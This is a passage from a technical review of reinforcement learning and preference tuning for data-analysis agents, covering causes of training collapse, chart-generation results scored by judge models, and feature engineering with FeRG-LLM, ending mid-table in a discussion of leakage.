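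In the sales example, suppose two runs both remove the duplicate orders, but one later adds up the wrong column. The cleaning turn in the failed run gets a negative advantage even though it was good. Unless the two cleaning turns match word for word, that penalty can also lower the probability of the similar turn in the correct run, much as penalizing a rejected output in DPO can lower the probability of the chosen one.

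Deng and colleagues found that failed runs often had good first turns. By update 140, about 60% of failed runs began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct run. They also found that the model gave its own text a lower probability after more rounds of search results. In their theory, the damage is greatest when failed runs are improbable and similar to correct ones.

To measure the effect of training directly, they took questions with both right and wrong runs. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, checked how the probabilities of the correct runs had changed, and then reset the model. Between updates 120 and 140, more than half of these questions had correct runs that became less likely after an update meant to reinforce them. The test used only 50 training questions, but a team could easily repeat it on its own agent.

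Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a turn in a successful or zero-advantage run becomes less likely than it was under the version of the model that produced it. Suppose a turn has three tokens whose log-probabilities change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The total falls by 0.3, so the penalty applies to the two tokens that fell and adds up to 0.4 before averaging. If the changes were +0.5, −0.1 and −0.1, the turn as a whole would be more likely and there would be no penalty.

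Without the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed at around update 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about update 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 updates. Average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the larger base model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version. The lower figures come from the best checkpoints before collapse in an earlier paper, so the gains are not inflated by comparison with a collapsed model.

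These experiments show that stopping the fall in probability can stop the collapse. They don't fully establish that the fall caused it, because any strong enough limit on how much the model changes might also have worked. A KL penalty of similar strength would be a useful comparison.

The LLDS penalty is zero on the first update from a new batch of runs, because the current model is still identical to the one that produced the runs. The penalty therefore has an effect only if a team makes several updates from the same batch. A team that makes one update per batch would have to compare the model with an older version instead.

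### One score for unequal turns

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that collapse comes mainly from giving every turn in a run the same advantage and from the noise in advantages calculated from a few runs. They think the model trains too much on easy turns because these receive as much credit as difficult ones.

They tested GRPO in five configurations, using WebShop and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares. It crashed in three of them: both models on Sokoban, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on WebShop when it wrote out long reasoning. They then tried to repair the WebShop configuration in three ways:

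- **Removing the division by the standard deviation**, as Dr. GRPO does, did not prevent the crash.
- **Removing the KL penalty** had almost no effect.
- **Using more questions and fewer runs per question** delayed the crash slightly but did not improve the final result.

The first result suggests that GRPO's magnification of small differences in reward was not the main cause here.

Switching to PPO did prevent the crashes. Its value model can update the predicted reward during a run, which separates good turns from bad ones. Suppose the predicted reward for a run on the sales table rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after the agent removes the duplicates, then falls to 0.1 after it overwrites a column. If we ignore later changes in the prediction, removing the duplicates has an advantage of 0.1 and overwriting the column has an advantage of −0.5. GRPO would have given both turns the same negative advantage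 because the run failed.

Turn-PPO makes one forecast per turn instead of one per token, as ordinary PPO does, which leaves more room to discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, a reward ten turns later keeps 90% of its value. With the same discount per token, a reward 1,000 tokens later keeps only 0.004%, so it has almost no effect on the early turns.

Both versions of PPO prevented all three crashes, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using a value model than for working turn by turn. Turn-PPO scored clearly higher on Sokoban, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop, where 1 is a perfect score. Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that PPO was very sensitive to its learning rates, and that the value model's rate had to be five to ten times the policy's.

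The simplest remedy in their results, turning off Qwen3's long reasoning, got the least attention. With long reasoning off, standard GRPO no longer crashed on WebShop and scored 0.78, whereas the best PPO version with it on scored only 0.55. It is probably worth trying a shorter reasoning limit before adding another network, although an analysis agent may need more reasoning than a shopping agent, and DPO on SQL worked much better with written reasoning than without it.

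### Long and repetitive reasoning

RAGEN, a 2025 framework for training agents on games and similar tasks, introduced the term "Echo Trap" for a collapse in which the agent settles into repeating the same reasoning patterns. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem they call hesitation, in which the agent keeps writing after it has stopped learning anything new, or repeats an unproductive action over several turns. For example, an analysis agent might repeatedly print the same table with slightly different code.

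T²PO is meant to detect hesitation during a run. At each token, it combines two measures of the model's uncertainty. When the combined signal hardly changes over a stretch of text, T²PO ends the reasoning and makes the model choose an action. It also compares the average signal in each turn with that in the previous turn. If the two are almost equal, it discards the new turn and samples another.

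The 4-billion-parameter model completed 81.6% of WebShop tasks when trained with T²PO and 79.2% with a fixed limit on reasoning instead. It completed only 65.9% when rewarded for shorter answers, perhaps because the reward also discouraged useful reasoning.

The tests of T²PO's separate parts are harder to interpret. The success rate fell to 73.3% without the rule that ends reasoning and to 63.7% without the rule that resamples turns. But the method T²PO builds on, which has neither rule, scored 73.8%. Either the rule that ends reasoning does harm when used alone, or results vary too much between training runs for these comparisons to be reliable.

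Resampling could also discard useful turns in data analysis. Cleaning two similar columns in two similar turns is sensible, and the model may be equally certain both times. Before using such a rule, a team should check which turns the rule would discard from successful runs.

Training can collapse into repetition or garbled text, and entropy moves in opposite directions in the two cases. Entropy rose in Dou's experiment, which produced garbled text, and in Deng and colleagues' experiments, because the models became less certain of every token. In DataMind, a fixed high weight on SFT made entropy fall because the model stuck to the examples' patterns. Encouraging more varied output after every collapse could therefore worsen the kind in which entropy rises.

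### When training uses different text or software from the run

GRPO's probability ratio assumes that only the model's weights change between producing a run and training on it. That assumption fails if the agent sees a shortened history during the run but training uses the full history. Analysis agents are at particular risk because developers often shorten long tables and error messages to fit the model's input limit.

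In *RTPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent that used a Python interpreter and web search. They calculated the ratio of a token's average probability during training to its probability when the agent wrote it, which should be 1 if nothing else has changed. With GRPO, the ratio began at about 0.89 on mathematics tasks and 0.80 on knowledge tasks. The lower limit of the usual clipping range is 0.8, so a typical token on knowledge tasks was already at that limit before the model had learned anything.

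Reverse-turn policy optimisation (RTPO) stores the exact text the agent saw and reuses it in training. It also works backwards from the last turn. At each turn, it restores the saved state, samples several alternatives, continues each to the end and compares the results. Since all the alternatives start from the same state, earlier mistakes do not affect the comparison.

Like IPR, this requires saving the interpreter state at every turn. It also takes a lot of computation. With seven alternatives at each turn of a ten-turn run, the agent would have to produce 395 turns, compared with 80 for a standard group of eight runs.

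| Training | Average score on eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0 |
| GRPO | 53.7 |
| SeeUPO, which updates the model turn by turn | 57.7 |
| RTPO | 61.7 |

Li, Cao and colleagues say that RTPO improves on GRPO by 21.5%, but this figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model. RTPO scores 8.0 points higher than GRPO, an improvement of 14.8%. The benchmarks cover mathematics and general knowledge, not data analysis. One of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, but RTPO's seven extra correct answers there account for 2.9 of the 8.0 points. The results table gives one score for each method and benchmark, without showing how scores vary across seeds.

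A second experiment suggests a simpler solution. When every method had the full history during runs, the mismatch disappeared and scores rose a lot. SeeUPO went from 20.0% to 73.3% on AIME 2024. RTPO then averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, only one point above ARPO, another method that branches runs partway through. If the full history fits, a team should use it before trying anything more complicated. Otherwise, it should store the shortened version and train on exactly that text.

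Software differences can also change a token's probability, even when the weights and text are identical. Teams usually generate runs with a program built for speed, such as vLLM, and calculate updates with another, which can produce slightly different numbers. Deng and colleagues cite *When Speed Kills Stability* (2025), which attributes collapse to this mismatch. Wang and colleagues point to the related shortcuts of generating runs at lower numerical precision and continuing long runs while the model is being updated.

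A team can separate these causes by passing the same stored tokens through both programs before any update. If the probabilities differ, the software or its precision is responsible. If they agree but the ratio during normal training is still far from 1, the text or the model version probably differs. Li, Cao and colleagues also used separate programs for generation and training, but RTPO's average ratio stayed at 1.0, which suggests that most of the mismatch there came from the text. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so individual tokens are worth checking too.

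### How much results vary between seeds

When training is unstable, the random seed, which sets things like which tasks the agent receives first, can determine whether a run succeeds or collapses. Wang and colleagues trained agents from the same fine-tuned model with three seeds and tested them on WebShop and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. One of their baselines was GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken from identical situations.

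| Method | WebShop, 4B model (%) | WebShop, 8B model (%) | ALFWorld, 4B model (%) | ALFWorld, 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.6 ± 4.1 | 69.5 ± 8.0 | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 80.7 ± 6.4 |
| GiGPO with DAPO's dynamic sampling | 74.0 ± 8.2 | 78.4 ± 5.1 | 80.9 ± 1.4 | 89.1 ± 4.8 |
| T²PO | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 82.4 ± 0.6 | 90.2 ± 1.4 | 92.4 ± 1.4 |

T²PO had the highest average in all four columns, and its results varied much less on WebShop. But on ALFWorld with the smaller model, they varied about as much as those of GiGPO with dynamic sampling and more than those of GRPO. The paper describes gains of roughly 8–12 points over the previous best method on ALFWorld. In the table, the gain is 9.4 points for the smaller model but only 3.4 for the larger one.

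Three seeds are better than one but still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the baseline's 74.0% runs from about 54% to 94%. The difference between T²PO and that baseline could therefore be due to chance, although T²PO's consistent lead makes a real improvement more likely.

Three stable runs also don't prove that a method is stable. If a third of runs collapse, three in a row will still succeed 30% of the time. DataMind's experiments each took up to two days on a machine with eight A100 processors, so three seeds would take up to six days on one machine. A team that can run only three seeds should report every result, including collapses, because an average over only the surviving runs would hide them.

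### Which explanation fits the evidence

The explanations differ on where collapse begins. Deng and colleagues trace it to the falling probability of correct runs; Li, Zhou and colleagues to noisy scores shared across unequal turns; Wang and colleagues to unproductive reasoning; and Li, Cao and colleagues to the mismatch between runs and training. Dou emphasises the loss of differences in reward, but that explains the end of the collapse he describes better than its beginning.

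Falling probability and shared scores are overlapping explanations, because sharing one score across a run penalises a good first turn in a failed run. The LLDS experiment helps to separate them, because it still shared one score across all turns, but training stayed stable once its penalty stopped correct runs from becoming less likely. So shared scores don't inevitably cause collapse, at least for search agents with up to three turns. DataMind's results fit this, since its SFT loss directly raises the probability of good runs while its DAPO loss still shares one score across each run.

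Long reasoning can contribute to collapse but isn't necessary for it. Turning off reasoning prevented a crash on WebShop, but the search agents collapsed even though the length of their responses had hardly changed.

The evidence on PPO is mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that it prevented crashes, and Deng and colleagues also describe it as more stable than GRPO for search. But with Wang and colleagues' smaller model on WebShop, PPO averaged 61.9% and GRPO averaged 68.6%, and PPO varied slightly more between seeds. Wang and colleagues started every method from a fine-tuned model and penalised format errors, which may have already prevented the worst failures. PPO therefore seems most useful when GRPO crashes despite a good starting model.

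A KL penalty does not reliably prevent collapse either. Dou's model collapsed with a coefficient of 0.10, and Li, Zhou and colleagues' GRPO runs crashed at 0.001. For an analysis agent, the best-supported starting point is DataMind's combination of initial SFT and an SFT loss whose weight gradually decreases. The remedies from other fields are worth adding when the log shows a particular fault.

### Finding the fault in a failing run

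| What the log shows | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it | Remedy | Tested on analysis tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More turns without valid code or an answer | Void turns | Read a sample of runs and count void turns at each checkpoint | Remove affected runs from the loss; do more SFT first | DataMind used both, but without a separate test of the filter |
| Identical scores in every group and a policy loss of zero | No differences left to learn from | Count groups with zero advantage and read their outputs | Return to an earlier checkpoint; add an SFT loss or rewards for single turns | SFT loss: yes, as prevention. CIGPO's turn rewards: no |
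| Correct runs become less likely while the reward rises | Likelihood displacement | Make one update on stored runs and compare probabilities before and after | LLDS penalty or SFT loss | SFT loss: yes, but without measuring displacement. LLDS: no |
| Entropy falls and runs become alike | Too much imitation | Restart from the same checkpoint with a lower SFT weight | Reduce the SFT weight during training | Yes, in DataMind |
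| Responses grow longer or repeat themselves without better results | Unproductive reasoning | Repeat a short training run with a reasoning limit | Reasoning limit or T²PO | No |
| Reward crashes although the checks above find nothing | Noisy advantages shared across unequal turns | Compare GRPO and PPO from the same starting model, with several seeds | PPO with a value model | No |
| Probability ratio is far from 1 before the first update | Different text, software or model version | Pass the same stored tokens through both programs | Train on the exact text the agent saw; match numerical precision | No |
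| Sudden timeouts or memory errors | Overloaded sandbox | Rerun the failed code on its own | Isolate runs, limit resources and stagger execution | DataMind used all three, but without a separate test |

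## Whether tuning makes charts better in people's eyes

The most detailed evidence on whether tuned models draw better charts comes from RL-Text2Vis, which Rahman, Islam and colleagues trained with GRPO to write a short answer and a plotting script in a single reply.

The researchers trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 1,749 questions from the Text2Vis benchmark and tested them on 236 others. They chose the reward's weights (half for the answer, a quarter each for the code and the chart) with a small grid search. The judges were untuned Qwen2.5 models. For the 14B model, Qwen2.5-14B scored the text and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored the charts. For the 7B model, 7B versions scored both.

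Each group had eight replies, the KL coefficient was 0.04 and the learning rate was 10⁻⁵. Two passes through the questions took 25 hours on four A100 GPUs for the smaller model and 50 hours on six H100s for the larger one. The stated batch of 384 groups per update would allow only about nine updates, but the training curves cover 150 steps, so the released code is a better source for the batch size for anyone repeating the experiment.

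GPT-4o scored the test results. The readability score covers things like labels, layout and colours, and the chart correctness score covers whether the chart answers the question and plots the data accurately. A reply passes if its code runs, its answer matches the reference and both chart scores are at least 3.5 out of 5.

| Model | Code runs (%) | Answer matches (%) | Readability | Chart correctness | Passes (%) |
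|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 78 | 29 | 3.12 | 2.94 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SFT | 87 | 36 | 3.42 | 3.28 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GRPO | 97 | 35 | 4.10 | 4.03 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 87 | 39 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 30 |

The chart scores rose by about a point each, and the pass rate doubled. The answers improved much less, and SFT did just as well on them, since the gap of one percentage point is only two or three questions. Even the rise in correct answers from 29% to 35% is only 14 questions and could be chance. The pass rate matches GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this doesn't show how the tuned model compares with current commercial models.

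GRPO's advantage over SFT came almost entirely from the charts. Of the replies with a correct answer, about half passed before training (14 of every 29), half passed after SFT (18 of every 36), and 83% passed after GRPO.

### Fewer crashes or better charts

A script that crashes draws no chart, and the averages seem to count it as zero. The results tables describe a scale of 1 to 5, but one average on another benchmark is 0.69, which is possible only if some outputs scored zero. If every crash did, dividing an average by the share of scripts that ran gives the average score of the charts that someone could actually look at. These are the resulting estimates:

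| Model | Readability before and after GRPO | Chart correctness before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.00 and 4.23 | 3.77 and 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 and 4.22 | 3.49 and 4.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.59 and 3.34 | 2.31 and 3.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.90 and 2.53 | 2.43 and 2.17 |

On this estimate, the 14B model's visible charts gained only 0.23 points for readability and 0.38 for correctness. The rest of the reported gain, roughly 80% for readability and 70% for correctness, came from fewer crashes. After SFT, the visible charts scored 3.93 for readability and 3.77 for correctness, no better than before training, so SFT seems to have helped only by preventing crashes.

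The 3B model's visible charts apparently got worse, although Rahman, Islam and colleagues report an improvement. The model's code ran 88% of the time after training, up from 67%, which was enough to raise the overall averages. Its answers didn't improve (13% before, 12% after), and its pass rate only rose from 3% to 4%.

The estimates may slightly understate how well the trained models do. A model that crashes less often also draws charts for harder questions, and those charts probably lower its average.

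### Which reward improved what

Rahman, Islam and colleagues also retrained the 7B model with parts of the reward missing:

| Rewards used | Code runs (%) | Answer matches (%) | Readability | Chart correctness | Passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 | 31 | 3.84 | 3.86 | 22 |
| All except format | 87 | 25 | 3.38 | 3.25 | 17 |
| All except answer | 89 | 24 | 3.79 | 3.82 | 19 |
| All except code and chart | 82 | 28 | 2.98 | 3.10 | 13 |
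| Answer only | 76 | 30 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 11 |
| Code only | 86 | 26 | 2.92 | 2.81 | 14 |
| Chart only | 79 | 26 | 3.22 | 3.05 | 14 |
| No training | 77 | 27 | 2.81 | 2.69 | 13 |

Each reward mostly improved the quality it measured. With the code reward alone, more scripts ran, but the visible charts were no more readable than before training (they scored about 3.4, down from 3.65). The chart reward alone hardly increased the number of scripts that ran, but it raised the visible charts' score to about 4.1. No single reward raised the pass rate by more than a point.

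Training raised the judge's scores for chart correctness at least as much as those for readability in both the 7B and 14B models, so the scores don't show that it improved the charts' looks more than their accuracy. But the answers barely changed, and chart correctness, which is GPT-4o's opinion, seems to have little to do with whether the answer is right. Dropping the answer reward cut the share of correct answers from 31% to 24%, while chart correctness only fell from 3.86 to 3.82.

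One explanation is that the judge overlooks wrong numbers. Another is that many charts are right although the written answers are wrong. RL-Text2Vis writes its answer before its code runs, so it has to work out the numbers without an interpreter. Its script could plot the shop's monthly revenue correctly while its answer gives the wrong total. The published scores can't separate these explanations, but a program could do so by comparing the plotted values with the table.

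The evidence on group size is weaker. The pass rate was 22% with groups of eight and 17% with groups of four, and chart correctness was 3.86 and 3.52. The difference in pass rate is only about 12 questions, and the larger groups also used twice as many replies per question.

The improvements carried over to three other benchmarks without further training. On NVBench, the 7B model's code ran 93% of the time, up from 75%, and chart correctness rose from 2.34 to 3.28. On VisEval, where a question may need several tables, chart correctness doubled but reached only 1.37. The VisEval result may be more realistic, because real analysis projects often involve several tables.

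### What the human check covers

Two annotators rated seven systems' replies to all 236 test questions. The systems were GPT-4o and the untrained, SFT and GRPO versions of both Qwen2.5 models. The human and automated scores correlated at 0.91 for answers and 0.88 for both readability and chart correctness.

This is a larger check than most papers on chart generation include, and it makes it likely that people would also have scored the GRPO models higher overall. However, Rahman, Islam and colleagues don't report the human scores for each system, even in the appendix, so readers can't tell how much higher. They also don't report how well the two annotators agreed. The annotators didn't see the automated scores, but the paper doesn't say whether they could tell which model drew each chart.

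Crashes may also inflate the correlations, just as blank plots can. About one in seven of these systems' scripts crashed. If the annotators and GPT-4o gave every crash a zero, and their scores for the other charts averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 0.7, a correlation of 0.88 over all replies would mean a correlation of only about 0.3 among those other charts. That would be weak evidence that people would notice an improvement of 0.23 points.

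A blind comparison of charts from before and after training would settle this much more directly. For each question, people would see the untrained and trained models' charts in random order, with the data table but without model names, and choose the better one or answer "no difference". Pairs in which one script crashed would be counted separately, because they don't need human judgment. If people had a preference in 200 pairs and chose the trained model's chart in 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 53% to 67%. At the rates that Xie and colleagues paid their crowd workers, rating both charts for all 236 questions would cost roughly $500–950.

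*ChartDesign* (2026) comes closest to such a test. Ten annotators each compared 40 pairs of charts, with one chart in each pair by a tuned model and the other by the original designer. They preferred the model's chart 65% of the time and the original 25% of the time. (The paper reports these as percentages of annotators, but 65% of ten people is impossible, so they are presumably percentages of judgements.) This suggests that people can like a tuned model's charts better than published ones, but it doesn't show what preference training adds. The model learned by imitating the design choices in human-made charts, and the annotators didn't compare its charts with those it drew before training.

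### DPO for vague requests

Rahman, Islam and colleagues left DPO out of their experiments because preference data was "not readily available" for their task. This is true of human preferences, but their judges scored eight replies to every question, so they could have paired the best reply with the worst and trained on those pairs with DPO. Comparing DPO with GRPO using the same judges would have been useful.

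Earlier work had also applied DPO to charts. *nvBench 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 7,878 deliberately vague requests, each with several valid charts. One request is for the "gross trend" of comedy and action films by year. The table has columns for both local and worldwide gross, and either a line chart or a bar chart could show the trend.

The researchers built the benchmark by taking a known chart and making parts of its specification ambiguous. A program then listed every valid way to resolve the ambiguity under a set of design rules, such as using a bar or line chart for a trend and a scatter plot for a correlation. A language model wrote a request to match.

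Their model, Step-NL2VIS (also called Step-Text2Vis), reasons in five steps: selecting the data, picking a chart type, assigning columns to axes and colours, deciding on any grouping or averaging, and writing the final charts. After SFT, the researchers ran it on 750 development questions and found the first wrong step in each reply. They paired that step with the benchmark's correct one, kept the earlier steps the same, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The preferences came from design rules and language models, not from people choosing between charts.

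The researchers scored the models on F1, which combines the share of proposed charts that were valid with the share of valid charts that the model found. With up to three charts per request, Step-NL2VIS scored 81.5% and an SFT model also based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.8%. But the SFT model didn't write out its reasoning, so without a result for the reasoning model before DPO, it's impossible to tell whether the difference comes from DPO or from the reasoning.

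A shop manager may benefit most from seeing several valid charts. If the request is "show sales by region", an agent could offer one chart of revenue and one of units sold instead of guessing which is wanted. Training on standard preference pairs might teach it to guess, because each pair marks one chart as worse even when both are reasonable.

### DPO and GRPO for copying charts

Several other groups have trained models to write code that reproduces a chart from an image. Success means matching the original chart, so this work provides little evidence about which charts people prefer, but it includes the clearest comparison of DPO and GRPO on charts.

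Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025), in *Enhancing Chart-to-Code Generation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used three rounds of DPO without human preferences. GPT-4o altered correct scripts one aspect at a time, such as the data, colours or labels, and a script with fewer alterations counted as better. The researchers also added the model's own scripts to the pairs, scored by a trained evaluator and by a program that compared the code. In the strictest version, they kept a pair only if both scores favoured the same script.

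This version improved all three models on ChartMimic, a benchmark that differs from their training data, though the gains were sometimes small. For Qwen2-VL-7B, GPT-4o's rating of similarity to the original rose from 30.6 to 33.3 out of 100. The share of scripts that ran rose from 57.6% to 62.1%, about the same as before SFT (62.2%).

The results were much worse when Zhang, Cao and Liao trained only on GPT-4o's altered scripts. Two of the three models scored lower on most measures than they had after SFT. On another benchmark, ReachQA, one model's code score fell from 33.9 to 15.1. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, because an altered script shares most of its code with the correct one, but the researchers didn't measure how the probabilities changed. They suggest using human feedback in future work.

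*Breaking the SFT Plateau* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO after SFT on 2.8 million charts. Increasing the SFT data from 2 million to 2.8 million examples had brought no further improvement. The table shows ChartMimic scores for matching details, such as text and colours, and for overall visual similarity.

| Training | Details | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.0 | 77.6 |
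| SFT, then DPO | 74.0 | 78.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 78.6 | 83.8 |

Ma, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO is superior for this task, but they used different training data for the two methods. For GRPO, the model was trained on eight of its own scripts per chart. For DPO, GPT-4.1 created each rejected script by altering two or three features of the correct one. DPO therefore trained the model to avoid mistakes that GPT-4.1 had introduced, which the model may never have made itself, and Zhang, Cao and Liao's results show how poorly this can work. A fair comparison would use the model's own scored scripts for both methods.

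In their experiments, GRPO with automatic checks of the code alone reached 78.1 for details and 82.7 for visual similarity, using 240 hours of processor time. The checks compared the plotted values (within 5%), chart type, layout and text with those of the original chart. Adding a visual judge in a second stage raised the scores to 78.6 and 83.8 but increased total processor time to 576 hours. When a reference chart exists, simple checks can apparently provide most of the benefit, even for how the chart looks.

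Ma, Chen and colleagues used human ratings to help choose the judge. They compared people's ratings of 200 charts with scores from five automated scorers. GPT-4.1 agreed with people most, but they used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which came second and was cheaper. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored the charts for the smaller RL-Text2Vis model, agreed with people least.

### Where the preferences came from

Other recent systems use different combinations of rules and judges. *Chart Specification* (2026) checks plotted values and structure with rules that depend on the chart type. *Learning Only with Images* (2025) rewards similarity between the source image and the rendered copy. *ChartEditor* (2025) trains a model to edit existing charts, and *OpusAnimation* (2025) trains one to create animated charts. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) found that a chart with overlapping text could still get full marks from the rules, so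 it combines them with a judge. In *ViCo* (2026), the model revises its chart over several turns.

| Work | Training | What supplied the preferences or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, Islam and colleagues | GRPO | Reference answers and code, execution, judge models |
| Luo and colleagues | DPO | Design rules and language models |
| Zhang, Cao and Liao | DPO | GPT-4o's alterations, a trained evaluator, code comparison |
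| Ma and colleagues | GRPO | Code comparison, execution, a judge model |
| Ma and colleagues | DPO | GPT-4.1's alterations |
| *Chart Specification* | GRPO | Format, execution and rules for values and structure |
| *Learning Only with Images* | GRPO | Includes similarity to the source image |
| *ChartEditor* | GRPO | Format, execution and rendering |
| *OpusAnimation* | GRPO | Model scores for code and video, with −0.25 for failed renders |
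| *MM-ReCoder* | Reinforcement learning | Rules for chart elements, a judge model, format |
| *ViCo* | Reinforcement learning | Match between the final chart and the target |

None of these systems learned directly from people's choices between charts. Such work may exist, but there is no good evidence yet on whether training on human preference pairs would improve a model's charts more than training on judge scores does.

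### A chart at turn 12

Most of these systems answer one request with one chart. An analysis agent may draw its chart in turn 12, after loading, cleaning and summarising the data, which changes how much it would benefit from the same tuning.

Preventing crashes would probably matter less for an agent that can read the error message and try again. If 78% of scripts ran and each attempt were independent, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 95%. Difficult charts are likely to fail repeatedly, but retries should still remove many of the crashes, and preventing crashes accounts for most of RL-Text2Vis's improvement. The improvement in visible charts is more relevant, and for the 14B model it was fairly small.

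Answer correctness could improve more for an agent than it did in RL-Text2Vis. An agent can print a figure such as total revenue before it writes the answer and labels the chart, so it doesn't have to do the arithmetic unaided.

The chart judge would also need more than the chart and the final table, because by turn 12 that table may differ from the file the manager uploaded. If the agent wrongly deleted 200 orders in turn three, a perfectly drawn chart of the remaining orders would still be misleading, and the judge couldn't detect the error. Automatic checks on the number of rows therefore matter here too.

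Half of the RL-Text2Vis reward depends on a reference answer, and another eighth on whether the code's intent matches reference code, so those parts would be unavailable for an open-ended request. Chart-copying systems need a target image, which the manager doesn't have either. *ViCo* shows how to reward a chart that the model revises over several turns, but its score also comes from comparing the final chart with a target.

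Some of the automatic checks would still work. *MM-ReCoder* intercepts Matplotlib's drawing functions to record the text in a chart, and the same technique could record the plotted values. A program could compare these values with the agent's saved table without a reference chart, and compare label positions to find overlaps. The judge would then only have to score what is hard to check with code, such as whether a line chart of revenue by region answers the manager's question.

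Gan and colleagues argue that if the judge also guides earlier stages of a pipeline that profiles data, draws charts and writes insights, its mistakes can accumulate, and they use a separate judge for each stage. They used these judges to discard weak outputs, not to train a model. In training, separate scores could also keep a poor chart in turn 12 from counting against good data cleaning in turn 3.

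## Feature engineering and model choice

Features and predictive models are easy to rank by a metric such as AUC, but an analyst choosing between them must also weigh other factors.

### Pairs ranked by AUC

Ko and colleagues trained FeRG-LLM, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to propose new columns for a table. The model receives a description of the problem and the names and meanings of the existing columns, but none of the values. It generates a reason for each idea before it writes any code.

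The SFT data came from about 7,190 papers and other documents on data analysis. GPT-4o-mini extracted the features and the thinking behind them from each document, which is the closest the method comes to learning from human experts. But the instructions let GPT-4o-mini make up features when a document contained none, so it probably invented some of the examples.

For DPO, the researchers used eight public datasets with two possible outcomes, such as whether a company went bankrupt. For each dataset, they sampled 30 sets of features, added each set to the table, trained XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and measured the AUC. They then paired every set with every other set for the same dataset and marked the one with the higher AUC as chosen. This gives up to 435 pairs per dataset and 3,480 in total. The pairs contain the model's written reasons but not its code.

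They kept every pair, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear win. Their smallest dataset covers 748 blood donors. If they tested on a fifth of the donors, as in their later experiments, an AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Two feature sets tested on the same donors share much of that error, but many of the close pairs must still have roughly random labels.

They tested the model on 14 other classification datasets:

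| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| XGBoost with the original columns | 0.808 |
| CAAFE, a prompt-based tool | 0.812 |
| FeatLLM, a prompt-based tool with a simpler final model | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untuned | 0.839 |
| FeRG-LLM before DPO | 0.845 |
| FeRG-LLM after DPO | 0.848 |

DPO raised the AUC on 13 of the 14 datasets, so the effect is probably real, but the median gain was only about 0.002. It also reduced the error on three of four regression datasets, although all the training pairs came from classification. The exception was a dataset on Parkinson's disease. (The text of the paper names the concrete dataset instead, but the results table contradicts this.)

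Most of the improvement over the original columns came before DPO, and the test procedure probably inflated it. In each experiment, the researchers kept generating feature sets until three had beaten the original columns or 15 in a row had failed, and then recorded the best AUC. For sets of up to five features, they also tried every combination, which means 31 models for a set of five. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set for making these choices. If 31 combinations of useless features each moved the AUC up or down at random, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best one would still look about 0.01 better than the original columns.

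Comparing the model before and after DPO is fairer because both versions went through the same procedure, but a version that proposes more features still has more combinations to choose from. In the one example that Ko and colleagues print from both versions, the model proposed two features before DPO and three after, which raises the number of combinations from three to seven.

The lead over the 70-billion-parameter model is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly 90% of it comes from one dataset about clicks on advertisements. On that dataset, FeRG-LLM raised the AUC from 0.639 with the original columns to 0.816, but its results varied widely between experiments (± 0.086). An analyst would want to inspect the features before believing such a large and erratic jump.

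### What the features contain

Nobody seems to have rated FeRG-LLM's features. Ko and colleagues compared the wording of the reasons before and after DPO, but the comparison shows only that the reasons changed. They print features for three datasets, and an analyst would reject some of these features.

For a dataset on soybean yields, the model proposed as a feature the average number of pods per plant across four repetitions of an experiment. Its code adds the pod counts from the four repetitions and divides by four. But each row belongs to a single repetition, so three of the four terms are always zero, and the result is that row's own pod count divided by four. XGBoost splits data by the order of the values, which the division doesn't change, so the new column adds practically nothing.

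For a health survey, the tuned model created an average health metric by adding a person's body mass index, blood glucose and a yes-or-no answer about diabetes, then dividing by three. The full set of features raised the AUC to 0.768, from 0.753 with the features proposed before DPO, but the values of the average health metric would be hard to explain to a doctor.

The most worrying example comes from a dataset for detecting fraudulent Ethereum payments. The model proposed a sensible feature, the total amount that a sender had transferred "within a given time frame", but its code adds up all of the sender's payments in the table. When a payment is assessed in January, the sender's June transfers haven't happened yet, but this column includes them. Both FeRG-LLM and the larger Llama model raised the AUC on this dataset from 0.879 to about 0.97, but it is unknown how much of the gain came from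 later payments.

This also shows a weakness in training on the reasons alone. If such a proposal wins its pair, DPO reinforces a description of a valid feature because of the AUC of a different, invalid one.

### A leaking feature that wins its pair

Analysts call this problem leakage, meaning that a feature contains information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. Suppose that every 30 June the shop wants to predict which customers will order again by the end of September. It trains a model on last year's customers, because it already knows which of them ordered again. Each repeat order earned 50 loyalty points.

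| Customer | Ordered again? | Points on 30 June | Points on 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
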